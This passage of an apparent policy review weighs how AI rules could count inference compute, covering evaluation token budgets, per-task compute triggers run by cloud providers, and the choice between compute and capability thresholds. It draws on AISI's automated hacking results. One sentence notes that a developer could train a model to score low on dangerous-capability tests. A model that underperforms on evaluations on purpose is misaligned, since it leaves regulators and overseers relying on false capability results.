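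In his ICML talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown, who worked on o1, makes a similar case to developers. He argues that a single score hides trends that matter for safety, and proposes that evaluators publish curves of performance against compute. He also proposes that developers account for realistic high-compute use in their preparedness frameworks, which are company policies on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. The abstract doesn't specify how much compute counts as realistic, and a regulator who adopted the idea would have to.

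AISI already publishes such curves for its hacking tests, and OpenAI includes them across levels of reasoning effort in its GPT-5.6 system card, but both do so voluntarily.

### What the existing rules say about test budgets

According to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the EU's Code of Practice obliges developers of the most advanced models to account for inference compute. This is much weaker than a rule that tests must allow, say, 50 million tokens per run. Two developers could both claim to have accounted for inference and still report very different results for the same model.

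Developers' own frameworks probably do less to address capability that depends on compute. *The Inference Gap* says that they, like the AI Act, treat a model's capabilities as mostly fixed by training. OpenAI's newer system card suggests that this assumption is weakening in practice. But outsiders often can't check, since most of the published sources that McFadyen and colleagues examined gave no token limit. Requiring developers to state the inference budget would be the least burdensome of these reforms.

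Larger test budgets would still miss other ways of getting more from a finished model. *Comprehensive AI Governance Requires Addressing Non-Model Capability Gains*, a position paper, treats inference as one of three sources of improvement outside the model itself. Another is the software built around the model, whose contribution AISI could not fully separate from the model's in its hacking results. A developer might test at 100 million tokens with a plain agent, and a customer with a better agent might do as well with 10 million.

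### Rules that heavy use itself would set off

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, makes the proposal closest to a per-task trigger. He suggests making cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft responsible for noticing when someone's inference compute reaches "a certain threshold above the cumulative compute" used to train the model. They would report it to regulators, who could investigate, unless the use was authorised or came from a trusted party.

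Caputo doesn't say whether the count applies to a task, a customer or the model as a whole, and the level he suggests is far too high for one task. The 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example reaches the EU line after training on about eight trillion tokens. Running a model on a token takes roughly a third as much compute as training on it, so inference would use more compute than training after about 25 trillion tokens. That is enough for 250,000 runs at the 100-million-token limit AISI uses for complete attacks on a simulated network.

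Caputo's threshold might therefore cover an enormous automated research programme, but not a single break-in. The same arithmetic casts doubt on Caparelli Piochi's claim that the compute an agent uses can far exceed the model's training budget. The claim is true of all of a popular model's jobs combined, but a single run would have to be hundreds of thousands of times longer than AISI's longest to use that much compute.

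Caputo warns that the scheme would be more intrusive than counting training compute, because regulators would have to learn what people were using the compute for. He adds that it might fail if dangerous abilities do not need extraordinary amounts of compute, since dangerous use would then look like any other use. AISI's hacking results suggest that some attacks already do not need that much.

Other works only raise the possibility of a threshold that counts inference compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* discusses whether an inference threshold could be used alongside one for training, but warns that counting inference may be impractical because developers rarely publish the data. Ord considered a threshold that includes inference and thought it would face serious problems, since it would have to regulate how models are used.

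*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sets out eight proposals for agreements between states, four of which contain numerical limits. The limits apply to training compute, to compute used in further training after the main run, or to the processing speed of a group of chips. Under one proposal, a facility needs a licence or monitoring above 10^17 operations per second. A facility just under that line could do the arithmetic for a 100-million-token run of the 200-billion-parameter model in about seven minutes, so the limit would not block an attack that needed one such run.

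None of the laws these works describe contains a per-task trigger. According to Ansari, the EU Act, the revoked US order and the UK's non-statutory code impose no duty tied to inference. California's SB 53 applies to companies based on their training compute and revenue. These surveys leave out most US state laws and many drafts, so one of those could contain such a trigger.

### Could providers operate a trigger?

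Counting tokens would be the easy part of regulating inference. Ansari rated twenty ways of governing inference by how close they are to use, and put per-request token counting in the group closest to use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already report token use for each request, and they count cached and reasoning tokens separately. The rating reflects the technology's commercial use and doesn't assess whether a regulator could trust the figures.

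Ansari rated twenty methods against twelve types of adversary, defined by their capability and whether they build, host, modify or only use the model. Token counting was relevant to six types and adequate against three. None of the methods was adequate against a state-level organisation that hosts the model itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person re-rated seven of the methods for readiness and agreed exactly on five.

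A trigger would also require providers to work out which requests belong to the same task. They can trace requests to an account, but a user can open several accounts, and an honest customer may run many unrelated jobs from one. Rules on identifying customers were developed around large, long-running training contracts, whereas inference consists of a vast number of small requests, often sent by programs. Checking what those requests are for would expose much more of people's private activity than checking a training run would.

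Cloud companies might not detect large inference workloads. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that inference, unlike training, spreads easily over many smaller data centres, which makes customer checks and data-centre monitoring less effective. With an open-weight model, there may be no provider to count the compute used.

### Compute triggers or capability triggers?

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he asked whether regulation should be based on the number of computations or should directly "evaluate the system's actual risks." A capability trigger would take the second approach by imposing duties based on what a model can be shown to do.

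A capability threshold measures something closer to harm than compute, and it also catches models that a compute threshold misses. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites a drug-discovery model that researchers repurposed to find toxic molecules, which proposed tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Specialised models like it can need far less training compute than a general chatbot.

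Defenders of compute thresholds reply that somebody has to decide which models to test. Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that running full dangerous-capability tests on every new model would ruin start-ups and waste effort on models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. It recommends using training compute to choose which models to test, then using the results to decide what restrictions apply. If the tests found nothing dangerous at one compute level, the regulator would raise the threshold.

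Defenders of compute thresholds also distrust capability tests. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* notes that scores can change with small differences in wording, that a test can't easily prove a model lacks an ability, and that a developer could deliberately train a model to score low. Test results are also harder for outsiders to check than a count of operations, and they come only after the developer has paid to train the model, whereas training compute is known in advance.

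The first of these replies is weaker than it was. It assumed that the most heavily trained models become dangerous first, but a less heavily trained model can use more inference to catch up. Ruiloba Portilla defends the assumption because he found that models trained with more compute scored higher at every inference budget, which would mean that the most heavily trained model is still the one to test first. But he compared groups of models on ordinary benchmarks, and attackers don't need the best model if an older one with a large budget is good enough.

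Several advantages of a training threshold also disappear if the threshold applies to the compute used on a single task. A developer can estimate a training run's compute in advance, but nobody knows how many tokens an agent will use until it stops. A training run above the threshold costs millions of dollars, so the law reaches only companies that can afford to comply, whereas AISI paid about $10 for a hacking run capped at 50 million tokens. A developer who stays under a training threshold by using less compute usually gets a weaker model, but a user who stays under a per-task threshold by splitting the job may lose little if each part can pass its progress to the next.

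A per-task count of compute rises while the task runs, so a provider could pause a run for a check before it finished, which no training threshold allows. This would be useful if large runs were usually the dangerous ones.

Capability triggers also depend on compute. If a law applied to any model able to complete AISI's 32-step network attack, whether it covered a particular model would depend on whether the test allowed 10 million tokens or 100 million. Someone would have to choose a test budget and write it into the law.

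Choosing a test budget takes less precision than setting a per-task trigger, though, because if the budget is too high, the developer just pays for some unnecessary computing. If a per-task trigger is too high, attackers can stay below it, and if it is too low, it catches ordinary software jobs. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* mentions capability thresholds that assume large inference budgets as one possible tool, but does not call for ending compute thresholds. It notes that the EU could adopt such capability thresholds under its existing AI Act, which lets regulators designate a model by its capabilities. California could not do so under SB 53.
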